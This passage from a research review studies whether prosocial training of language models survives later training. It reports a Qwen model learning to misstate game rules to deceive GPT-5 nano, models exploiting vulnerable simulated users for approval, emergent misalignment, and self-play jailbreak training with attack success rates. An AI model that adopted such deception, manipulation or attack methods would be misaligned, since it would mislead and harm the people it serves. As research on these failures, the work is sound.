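The honesty about hands did not last when the partner changed. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. The Qwen model did poorly at first, but after roughly 150 training steps it began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and the gap in reward widened. One method was to misstate which hand beats which while proposing a split in its own favor. GPT-5 nano accepted such claims, as did an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, which reasoned about the arithmetic of the split without considering that its partner might be lying.

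The experiment with GPT-5 nano used a single seed because of the cost, so the 150-step figure is only a rough guide. It is still the most useful number in this literature for studying persistence, because deceiving a partner about the rules, unlike defecting by saying "B", is a strategy with several parts, and the model needed a measurable amount of training before it worked.

The agents lied to a gullible partner but not in self-play, where both players demand ten coins regardless of the messages, so a lie gains nothing. An evaluator who watched only the self-play games would have concluded that greedy training produces honest agents.

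### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues trained agents in Trust-and-Split with a prosocial reward, the sum of both players' rewards, which is the same as Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian reward. These agents reached the maximum possible reward with one another. Greedy agents easily exploited them, however, because the prosocial agents' training had not taught them to stop cooperating with a partner that took everything.

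Their other remedy, Advantage Alignment, leaves the reward selfish and changes how the agent learns from it. Ordinary training credits each action with its advantage, meaning how much better the agent did after that action than in comparable runs. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. For player 1 at turn t, the credit is

$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1,$$

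where A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum is a record of how well player 1 has done so far in the game, with recent turns counting more.

In an invented example with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, a generous action has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and +3 for player 2. If the game has gone well for player 1, with the sum at +2, the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 2 = 4.4, and training makes the action more likely. If the game has gone badly, with the sum at −2, the credit is −1 − 5.4 = −6.4, and the action becomes less likely. Player 1 therefore learns to treat player 2 well when the game has gone well for player 1, and badly when it hasn't.

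In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned Tit-for-Tat, which loses only the first round against a constant defector and so scores 9 points over ten rounds instead of 10. In Split No-Comm, they achieved about 86% of the benefit of full cooperation and learned a harsher strategy, in which a single defection by the partner could lead to lasting defection in return. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperators and almost always defected against greedy agents.

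The method was not fully reliable. Two of the eight seeds in Trust-and-Split and two in Split No-Comm ended in constant defection, and one in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. Piche and colleagues attribute the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used when generating text and those used in training, after which its language deteriorated. Setting β too high also caused problems, because agents could then raise the added term by making their own advantages negative.

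The same formula can reward an agent for harming its partner even when doing so lowers its own reward. Suppose that the game has gone badly for player 1 (−2 again) and that an action lowers its own advantage by one point and player 2's by three. The product of −2 and −3 is positive, and the credit is −1 + 5.4 = 4.4. Training would then encourage player 1 to retaliate at a loss to itself. This didn't produce spite in the games tested, because defecting is never the worse choice within a round. It might in a game like Harvest, where the shooter loses a point for a hit. Such retaliation could still benefit the agent later by deterring the partner, which would make it punishment and not spite in the strict sense.

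Advantage Alignment has no prosocial reward to remove, but a designer could drop its extra term by setting β to zero partway through training. Piche and colleagues trained three runs with β at zero from the start, and these did not learn to cooperate, but they report no run in which an agent first learned reciprocity and then continued training without the extra term.

We can infer part of the answer from another of their experiments. They froze the six successful agents from Trust-and-Split and trained new agents against them on ordinary selfish reward. The new agents learned to cooperate, because greedy behavior earned less reward against a partner that responded in kind. Selfish reward thus produced greedy agents in self-play and cooperative agents against a reciprocating partner. If an agent that had learned reciprocity then continued training on selfish reward, that reward would favor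 staying cooperative with a reciprocating partner, but not with one that never retaliates.

### Does the order of the rewards matter?

In both experiments, behavior mostly followed the latest reward. Gemma moved from defection toward cooperation when the reward became moral, and larger models moved from cooperation to greed when training rewarded them for their own payoff. Recovery under moral reward was incomplete, while the shift to greed was complete. Because the experiments used different models, this difference doesn't establish that selfishness is easier to teach than to undo.

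The experiments don't support that comparison because they used different models, payoffs and learning methods. The greedy models had no earlier phase of moral reward to overcome in those games. The moral phase in Gemma's training had a fixed length of 500 episodes, which may have been too short. A proper test of order would use one model and one game, and train one group of runs on selfish and then moral reward and another group on the reverse, with equal time on each. It would then check whether the two groups end up as far apart as would be expected from the last reward alone.

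Such a test would need a carefully chosen opponent. Over ten rounds with Baumann and colleagues' payoffs, a player that always cooperates with Tit-for-Tat earns 30 points, while one that always defects earns 13. A selfish agent that looked far enough ahead would therefore cooperate. If a model switched from moral to selfish reward kept cooperating with Tit-for-Tat, the effect of the moral training might have persisted, or the model might be cooperating because it earns more that way. An opponent that always cooperates would remove this ambiguity, because defecting against it earns more points in every round.

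The greedy models' earlier dispositions certainly survive in one respect, because Piche and colleagues trained the models with LoRA. This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.1% of the model's size. Deleting the additional weights restores the original model exactly, including its cooperative tendencies. If a developer instead used LoRA to train an exploitative model to be prosocial, whatever supported the exploitation would remain in the original weights, and anyone with access to the files could bring it back without retraining.

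### Moral training on games and harm elsewhere

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) trained language models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games, with no moral language in them, and then placed the models in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions there fell by up to 35%, which suggests that the rewards taught more than a preference for certain words.

The reduction appeared after training on repeated public goods games but not after training on two-player games of reciprocity. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which then grows and is shared equally. If there are four players and the pot doubles, a player who puts in 1 point loses half a point overall while each of the other three gains half a point, so the selfish choice is to put in nothing.

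One possible reason a group game would transfer better is that a model can do well in a two-player game by repeating its partner's last action, which requires no regard for anyone's welfare and is useless in a setting without a partner to copy. With several players whose contributions differ, there is no single action to copy, so the model may have to learn something more general about benefits to others. This is a guess, but it fits the effect of swapping the action words in Tennant and colleagues' two-player game, which was of the kind that did not transfer.

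The complexity of the game also had to match the model's ability. A failure to transfer may therefore be due to a game that was too hard or too easy for the model, so it doesn't show that moral reward in general has no wider effect.

The largest reduction in harmful actions was 35%, so most remained. The result still suggests that moral reward can change a model's disposition beyond the situation in which it earned the reward. A change this broad might be harder to undo than a preference for a word, or selfish training on the same games might reverse it just as broadly. *Pedagogical Games* reports how far the effect spreads, but not how long it would last under a different reward.

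### Selfish, moral, and selfish again

None of these studies brought back the selfish reward after training on the moral one. Tennant and colleagues stopped after the moral reward, and Piche and colleagues did not give their greedy agents a prosocial reward and then remove it. No one has reported how quickly a language model trained first on selfish and then on moral reward returns to exploitation when the selfish reward is restored.

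An experimenter could easily extend Gemma's training by restoring the selfish reward after the 500 selfish and 500 moral episodes, then counting the episodes until defection returned to its earlier level. As with the apple gatherers, the controls would be an untouched copy of Gemma and a copy given moral training without an earlier selfish phase.

Tracking the probability of defection would make the result easier to interpret. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so the experimenter can measure this probability even when it is far too small for defection to show up in play. If defection returned slowly from a probability of one in a million, the experimenter could recognize lack of practice as the reason. Some runs should also use new action words in the third phase. If a formerly selfish model relearns defection quickly with the old words but no faster than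 the untouched copy with new ones, what survived was a habit tied to the old words.

Trust-and-Split would be the better game for testing skill. A model could first learn to deceive a fixed partner such as GPT-5 nano, which took about 150 steps, then train on the summed reward until the deception stopped, and then train on its own payoff again. If the deception returned within, say, 20 steps, that would point to suppression, provided that a copy that skipped the first phase needed much longer. The main obstacle is variation between runs. Nobody yet knows whether 150 steps is typical, and a single run against GPT-5 nano took about 56 hours on one high-end GPU and roughly $300 in fees.

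## Further training of language models that were already aligned

Most language models in public use have gone through a much longer version of Gemma's moral phase. Developers train them to be honest, to refuse harmful requests and to consider the people their answers affect. This alignment training is broader than prosocial reward shaping, since much of it consists of imitating written examples instead of earning a reward. After it ends, someone trains the model further, usually on an objective that doesn't include anyone's welfare. In one experiment, 164 later examples overrode a trained motive, but in another, some models showed almost none of the harm that the reward allowed during 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

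### A motive overridden by 164 examples

A language model first learns to predict text (pretraining) and then learns from examples to act as an assistant. In midtraining, which comes between these stages, developers continue pretraining on documents written to describe the rules or motives they want the model to have. They hope the model will act on those motives in situations that no later example covers.

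Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this hope in an invented world called Dispatch. The model is a clerk who assigns trading runs to ships' crews, and it can follow one of two motives. Under "Coin", it picks the cheapest crew. Under "Charter", it ignores price and follows rules loosely based on egalitarian principles. Among the crews that are skilled enough and have done fewer than three runs that week, it picks the one with the fewest runs that year.

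Suppose one crew asks for 100 coins and has done nine runs this year, while another asks for 150 and has done two. The Coin motive favors the first crew, and the Charter motive favors the second. If the second crew asked for only 90 coins, both motives would favor it, so the clerk's choice would not show which motive it has. Baines and colleagues call such examples ambiguous.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, was midtrained on 190 million tokens about one of two motives. After general instruction training, it was trained on 8,192 Dispatch examples, which were either all ambiguous or included 164 (2%) that favored the opposite motive. The test used cases in which the motives conflict.

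| Midtrained motive | Followed after ambiguous examples only | Followed after 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

Smaller models and other amounts of midtraining were similarly sensitive. Most conditions had a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The conflicting data were stronger than the figure of 2% makes them sound, because every example that distinguished between the motives favored the new one. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they did nothing to preserve either. Both midtrained motives weakened even when the evidence was balanced, with a tenth of the examples favoring Charter and another tenth favoring Coin. Midtraining seems to have set a default that the model followed where later training left the choice open.

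After training on the 164 examples, the model still knew the Charter's rules in conversation and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model trained only on ambiguous examples. But it now followed the Charter much less as the Charter's crew became more expensive. Interviews alone would not have revealed this difference between the two models.

The trained motive also had less effect after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on examples. Baines and colleagues tested this on another model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using only ambiguous assignments, so the reward never favored profit over the Charter. When the model answered without reasoning first, midtraining raised Charter choices by 34% after supervised training but by only 8% after reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the Charter word for word but still chose the cheapest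 crew.

The experiment measures the loss of a prosocial motive. Choosing a cheap crew is hardly an attack, and the Charter model had no earlier phase of profit-seeking to return to.

### Harmless training that brings misbehavior back

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether good behavior survives later, unrelated training. Researchers studying persistence in language models have often tested instead whether alignment training removes misbehavior that experimenters deliberately introduced, as Hubinger and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

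De la Fuente and Conmy started with versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on answers reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, to reduce self-interested misbehavior. They then trained these models further on generic instructions with answers that Qwen itself had written. They measured how often the models committed murder or exfiltration (smuggling something out of the system that holds it) in simulated scenarios.

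Misbehavior rose back toward the original model's level. At the worst point, the model had lost 88% of the improvement from alignment training. A version that had also gone through midtraining lost 39%. In a hypothetical case where alignment training cut the rate of misbehavior from 50% to zero, these losses would bring it back to 44% and about 20%. Each version had only one run, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

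Generic instructions can't teach a model to commit murder in a simulation, so the return of this behavior suggests that alignment training had only suppressed it. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their unlearning experiments, where training on unrelated text restored performance on the material the models had been trained to forget. The models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had also fallen during alignment training and recovered at the same time as the behavior returned. Imitating Qwen's own answers may simply have moved the models back toward the original Qwen, in both their knowledge of science and their conduct in the scenarios.

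When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed Qwen's generic answers into the alignment training from the start, the model kept its good behavior and most of its science score. When they added the answers after alignment training instead, the science score recovered but the model lost some of its good behavior.

Midtraining helped here but failed in Dispatch, probably because the 164 examples used for later training in Dispatch directly contradicted the trained motive. The generic instructions used here contain no evidence against it.

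### Reinforcement learning and rare behavior

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers supplied in the training data. Reinforcement learning is usually "on-policy", meaning that the model learns only from answers it writes itself, so training can't reinforce a harmful answer that the model never gives. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this protection a safety buffer in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*.

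They used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards than the others more likely. The reward was the satisfaction of a simulated user. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning that they would be pleased by an answer that was bad for them in the long run. The other half preferred sound advice.

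Each run lasted 300 steps, with two prompts per step and five answers per prompt. That makes 3,000 answers, about 1,500 of them to gameable users. If a model encourages a harmful choice in one answer out of a hundred, it will do so about 15 times in a run at that rate, which gives the reward something to strengthen. At one in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that it never happens at all. (This treats harm as all or nothing. A model could also get there by degrees, through answers that are each slightly more encouraging than the last.)

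In the Therapy Talk environment, the model acts as a life coach for users with problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Eshuijs and colleagues had another language model score how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behavior, and compared the scores for gameable and other users. The gap between these scores measures how much the model exploits users for approval. Larger models showed a much smaller gap, and some showed almost none.

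Eshuijs and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had been through pretraining but not chat or safety training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as the base models showed little or no exploitation, so size alone does not explain the result. The base models serve here as a control that never received prosocial shaping, but an imperfect one, because chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including the instruction to act as a life coach.

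The buffer can also fail late in training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of the run, so a run half as long would have made it look safe. Its exploitation then rose sharply and overtook that of the two smaller Qwen models. The delay may have the same cause as the slow start in the matrix games, the factor p(1 − p). Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training held exploitation back at first, and that once it failed, the model was more capable of exploiting users than the smaller ones.

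In Therapy Talk, models could also earn reward harmlessly by asking the user questions, which raised the simulated satisfaction score. The larger models earned high rewards with much less harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows that a safety buffer can hold when good behavior is also rewarded, which is an easier test than one that rewards only harmful behavior.

### Where larger models did more harm

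The relation between size and harm reversed in the other two environments. In Action Advice, a user asks a general-purpose chatbot about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking to stay thin. In Political QA, the harmful strategy is to echo the user's political views. The table gives rank correlations across the 11 models. A correlation of −1 would mean that exploitation of gameable users always fell as model size or capability increased, and +1 that it always rose.

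| Environment | Model size and exploitation | General capability and exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political QA | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to find out why. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to break the link between larger size and more exploitation. Also describing the user as vulnerable moved the result slightly closer to that of Therapy Talk, but not reliably. The correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style, so that the model could no longer recognize a gameable user by an approval-seeking tone.

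Larger models thus seem better both at following explicit cues to be careful and at detecting when a user wants approval but hasn't said so. Which ability matters more depends on the environment. Safety training may make harmful encouragement rare when the model acts as a therapist talking to a patient, but leave it fairly common when the model acts as a friendly assistant whose user clearly wants approval.

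Standard safety tests mostly failed to predict which models would become exploitative. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt the user's opinion. Models that did well on it exploited users less in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87), but the test did not reliably predict exploitation in Therapy Talk.

### Safety training and the spread of misbehavior

A model that went through the same training without the safety data is a better control than a base model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used such "helpful-only" versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. It studied emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations.

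The measure was how often the model's answers to 44 unrelated prompts showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. One prompt is a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. This measure comes closer than most to capturing harm sought for its own sake, but it also counts unethical advice given without malice, and it covers only what the model writes.

Safety-trained GPT-4o and its helpful-only version became misaligned to a similar degree after supervised fine-tuning on bad answers. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for bad answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers, which the buffer mechanism also predicts. The two comparisons used different models, so the training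 method may not be the only reason for the difference.

Safety training did not stop o3-mini from learning to give incorrect answers when rewarded for them. Almost all the models, including the safety-trained ones, eventually reached the maximum reward. Safety training mainly limited how far the misbehavior spread beyond the rewarded task. Any model probably gives wrong answers often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior, while open malice is much rarer.

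Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad answers in supervised training. Misalignment on the 44 prompts appeared once between a quarter and three quarters of the examples were bad, depending on the subject, far more than the 2% that reversed the choice in Dispatch. These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different measures and the rest of their training data differed. The remaining examples here were correct answers, which counteracted the bad ones, while most of the Dispatch examples were neutral.

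Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into recognizable features, to identify a "toxic persona" feature that is active in text by morally questionable characters. With as little as 5% bad data, this feature became more active while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so the feature helps cause the misbehavior.

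Wang and colleagues quickly restored good behavior in a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The fast recovery suggests that training on insecure code had suppressed GPT-4o's good behavior without erasing it. The repair may not have erased the misbehavior either, since the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code at the end than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues think that training on an unrelated subject may mostly suppress the wider misbehavior and leave more of the tendency to write insecure code in place. Retraining both repaired models and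 an untouched copy of GPT-4o on insecure code, then comparing them, would show how much of the misbehavior remained.

### Rewarding good traits directly

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that is the closest thing to prosocial reward shaping in a large commercial model. The researchers devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and compared it with a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in each score after the harmful fine-tuning.

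| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With rewarded beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behavior rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The model with rewarded traits learned to give bad medical advice almost as well as the other model, but its behavior on other subjects deteriorated much less. The buffer mechanism can't explain this, because the fine-tuning supplied the bad answers. Something about the earlier training must have made the model's broader behavior harder to change.

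The protection may not come from the reward for good traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any kind of reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behavior, and their comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The comparison also does not explain why safety training did not similarly protect GPT-4o from supervised fine-tuning in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

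A test without retraining used a better control, a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the control's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model rewarded for good traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. With this control, the reward for good traits is a more likely cause of the smaller drop, but the test changed only the prompt, so it does not show how the models would respond to further training.

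### Traits that the reward does not target

Misbehavior can also become more common when nobody rewards it, if it tends to occur in answers that earn a high reward for some other reason. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the selection part of the equation amounts to

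$$\text{change in } p \;\propto\; p(1-p)\,\left(\bar{r}_{\text{with}} - \bar{r}_{\text{without}}\right),$$

where p is the share of answers with the trait and the two r terms are the average rewards of answers with it and without it. The reward does not have to depend on the trait itself. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers manipulate the user, and that these average a reward of 0.7 because they are also more confident, compared with 0.5 for the rest. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, which is positive, so manipulation would spread although nobody rewards it.

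Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help distinguish misbehavior that the later reward directly favors from misbehavior that merely accompanies success.

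The equation also implies that a model's starting point has a lasting effect, because a common trait gets more reinforcement than a rare one with the same advantage. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, gives these "rich-get-richer" dynamics as one reason to study how well aligned a model is before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

Rarity may protect less well against a trait that is useful in every training environment. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study reward-seeking, in which a language model reasons about what will be rewarded and does that. Reward-seeking can earn reward in every environment, so it can be reinforced more widely than a trick that works in only one. In the simplified model, reward-seeking could start out rarer than such tricks and still win out if training was more varied. Each tenfold drop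 in its starting probability required multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor. Reward-seeking is not harmful in itself, but a language model that had learned it would probably exploit people wherever doing so earned reward.

### Fragile suppression and protection through rarity

These experiments support two accounts of alignment training, both of which can be true of the same model. Alignment training may suppress misbehavior so weakly that a little further training brings it back, or it may make misbehavior so rare that later training has no instances of it to reward.

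Whether an aligned model keeps its good behavior depends a lot on who writes the answers it is later trained on. Even if unwanted behavior is rare beforehand, that rarity gives little protection when the later training supplies examples of the behavior, as in Dispatch and the supervised experiments on GPT-4o. It also gave little protection to the aligned Qwen models, which lost much of their good behavior when trained to imitate harmless answers.

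A model can avoid learning a harmful behavior under reinforcement learning if the behavior is rare in the situations that the training covers and a harmless answer can earn a similar reward. Both conditions held for the larger chat models in Therapy Talk. In Action Advice, the users' tone probably made harmful encouragement more common among the most capable models. Rarity also did not protect the language models that learned greedy play from individual reward, since asking for all the coins is an obvious move that a model will soon try.

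Developers can't easily tell in advance how much exploitation will develop during reinforcement learning. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled 100 answers from each model before training, and the amount of exploitation in those answers did not predict how much developed later. Small samples may be part of the reason. If none of 100 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would produce about 45 harmful answers to gameable users over a 300-step run.

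Eshuijs and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to harmful answers, which can show how rare these answers are even when sampling misses them. Within each family, larger models assigned harmful answers a lower probability. Larger models also exploited users less in Therapy Talk, but they exploited users more in the other two environments. The rarity of harmful answers before reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict whether the training will bring them back.

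## One model in two roles, and steering applied only when the agent acts

Harmful behavior can also return without further training. A developer may train one network to attack in one role and behave safely in another, so its behavior depends on the role the prompt assigns. Or a developer may leave a harmful agent unchanged and filter its choices, so it behaves well only while the filter is in place.

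### Opposite rewards for the same weights

Developers look for weaknesses in a language model by trying to make it produce harmful answers, which is called red-teaming, and then train it to resist the attempts that worked. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model both makes these attempts and learns to resist them.

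Each round starts with either a harmful request or a harmless one that is similar in form. The model is told to act as the attacker and rewrites the request, trying to get a harmful one answered or a harmless one refused. The same model then acts as the defender, responding to the rewritten request as an ordinary assistant would. A separate judge model labels the outcome. If the response is harmful, the attacker gains a fixed number of points and the defender loses the same number. If it is harmless, the reverse happens. The defender also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gains points when the defender gets this wrong.

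The attacker's and defender's rewards don't cancel out, because the two roles have different inputs and a policy gives a separate set of probabilities for each input. Training can make successful attacks more likely after the attacker's instruction and safe answers more likely after the defender's. In effect, the reward's harm term has opposite signs for the two roles.

Liu and colleagues also scored each role against its own average, which they found critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards. As an invented example, suppose the defender usually wins, so attacks average −0.8 and defenses +0.8. An attack that earns −0.5 is better than most attacks, so training should make it more likely. But it would look like a failure if measured against a common average of zero, as would nearly every other attack.

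The reward is zero-sum, apart from small terms for formatting and for keeping the request's original intent. The attacker earns points for the harm itself, so this is closer to harm for its own sake than most of the experiments described so far. But the attacker gives up nothing, and the only "victim" is a judge model reading text, so it isn't spite.

### Safety scores after self-play

The table shows results on adversarial requests from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training. In the last row, the starting model is a version of Llama modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

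| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 87% → 54% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86% → 49% | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74% → 37% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68% → 21% | 98% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1, refusals removed | 99% → 24% | 99% → 81% |

Safety improved on most other benchmarks too, but the models were still far from secure. An automated attacker that spread its attempts over several turns of conversation succeeded against the three trained Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time, compared with 76% to 88% before training.

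Practicing attacks seems to have made the model better at defending. When Liu and colleagues trained the largest Qwen model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks, 51% of the harmful requests succeeded, compared with 37% after self-play.

A short proof motivates the method. Suppose an unsafe answer scores below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at a Nash equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's average below zero. But at equilibrium the attacker can't do better by changing its strategy, so no prompt draws an answer that the judge considers unsafe.

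The proof concerns only the defender's answers. At equilibrium, the attacker still makes the best attacks it can, but they fail because the defense is good. The proof holds even if the shared network keeps all its attacking skill.

### Shared or separate weights

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one network for both roles. They argue that when the roles share weights, training for one can affect behavior in the other, for example by making the attacker refuse to attack. Their method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. The ordinary Llama model refused to write any attacks, so in the Llama experiments the attacker started from a version without refusals.

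They compared the methods on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of adversarial requests that led to harmful answers. These figures differ from those above partly because Paulus and colleagues used a different judge.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam (shared weights) | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |
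| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The main version of AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in more than its separate weights. Its judge compares two answers instead of scoring one, and the models that generate the training text are running averages of recent versions, which makes training steadier. The version with numerical scores is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, and it did only slightly better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench. This version also changed the attacker's goal, so separate weights may not account for all of that gap.

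A more direct comparison favors sharing weights. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar self-play system, then split it into two models that still trained against each other. The split made the defense worse in all 24 combinations of four models and six kinds of attack. For Qwen, attacks succeeded 1.3% to 3.0% of the time with shared weights and 4.9% to 7.1% with separate ones. Whether sharing helps or hurts the defender therefore seems to depend on the rest of the method.

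### Does learning to defend weaken the attacker?

The refusals that worried Paulus and colleagues occurred in Self-RedTeam, where the Llama attacker refused 25% of requests to write an attack. The three Qwen attackers refused about 0.1% or less.

The Llama attacker refused in a quarter of cases and did what it was told in the rest, so the refusals reflect its disposition and are not evidence that it had lost the skill. Defensive training may not have caused them, since ordinary Llama already refuses to write attacks before any self-play. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to this earlier habit.

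The Llama version without refusals is a better test because it had almost no habit of refusing to carry over. It refused 1.4% of the harmful requests in one benchmark before self-play and 85% afterwards. In the attacker role, it refused 7% of the time. Some of the defender's new caution had probably spread to the attacker, but confirming this would require knowing how often the model refused to attack before self-play. Liu and colleagues interpret the 7% as a sign that training partly corrects the refusals, but they compare it with the 25% for ordinary Llama, which started from different weights.

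Measuring an attacker's skill requires a target that doesn't change. Paulus and colleagues gave their trained Qwen attacker ten tries at each request. With the same weights, it succeeded on 56% of requests against the original Qwen but only 11% against the defender it had trained with. If an attacker's success rate falls during self-play, the defender may simply have improved.

The same weights can support a strong attacker and a strong defender. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen through self-play and tested its attacks on outside models. It succeeded in 84.5% of its attacks on a newer Qwen model, 59% of those on GPT-4o and 31.5% of those on Claude 3.5. Jailbreak-R1, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to attack, scored within two percentage points of it on all three. As a defender, the self-play model gave in to at most 3% of attacks.

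The comparison has no untrained Qwen attacker, so it doesn't show whether attacking skill grew or shrank during training. Training also rewarded attacks throughout, so the comparison can't show what would happen to that skill if a developer later rewarded only defense. That would be closer to the case of an apple gatherer that stops firing.

Another argument Paulus and colleagues give for separate weights is that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The low attack rates in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* are weak evidence against this, because safety benchmarks normally don't include the attacker's instruction. Only text separates the roles, so a user who sent that instruction to the finished model might well get it to write attacks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend three safeguards, all of which leave the attacking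 skill in place: telling the model to refuse prompts that resemble the attacker's instruction, monitoring its inputs and outputs with a separate classifier, and restricting access to the weights.

Separate weights let a developer release the defender and keep the attacker private, but they don't guarantee that the defender can't attack. In the Qwen experiments, AdvGame's attacker and defender started from the same Qwen model, and the defender may have kept whatever attacking skill that model had.

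### A filter that reweights each choice

A filter can make an agent behave better without training the agent. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues call this test-time policy shaping in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which every choice has labels for power-seeking and for harms such as deception and killing.

They first trained Q-learning agents to earn as many points as possible, one for each of ten games. They then trained separate classifiers on other games to recognize each kind of harm or power-seeking in a choice. While an agent plays, its own preferences and the classifier's are combined:

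$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{filter}}(a).$$

Here P<sub>agent</sub> is the agent's probability of choosing action a, and P<sub>filter</sub> is the filter's probability for the same action. α sets how much the filter counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Both probabilities come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The agent's scores are its estimates of how good each action is, and the filter's are the classifier's scores for the harm in question, with the sign reversed if the aim is to reduce that harm.

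Suppose a guard blocks a gate, and the agent can lie to him or pay a toll. The agent's estimates are 2.2 for lying and 0 for paying, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 90% and 10%. The deception classifier also scores lying at 2.2 and paying at 0. The filter reverses the signs of these scores, so it gives lying 10% and paying 90%. If α is 0.5, the agent lies with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

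The right-hand column below pairs a more honest agent, which would lie only 20% of the time, with a filter that favors lying at 90%.

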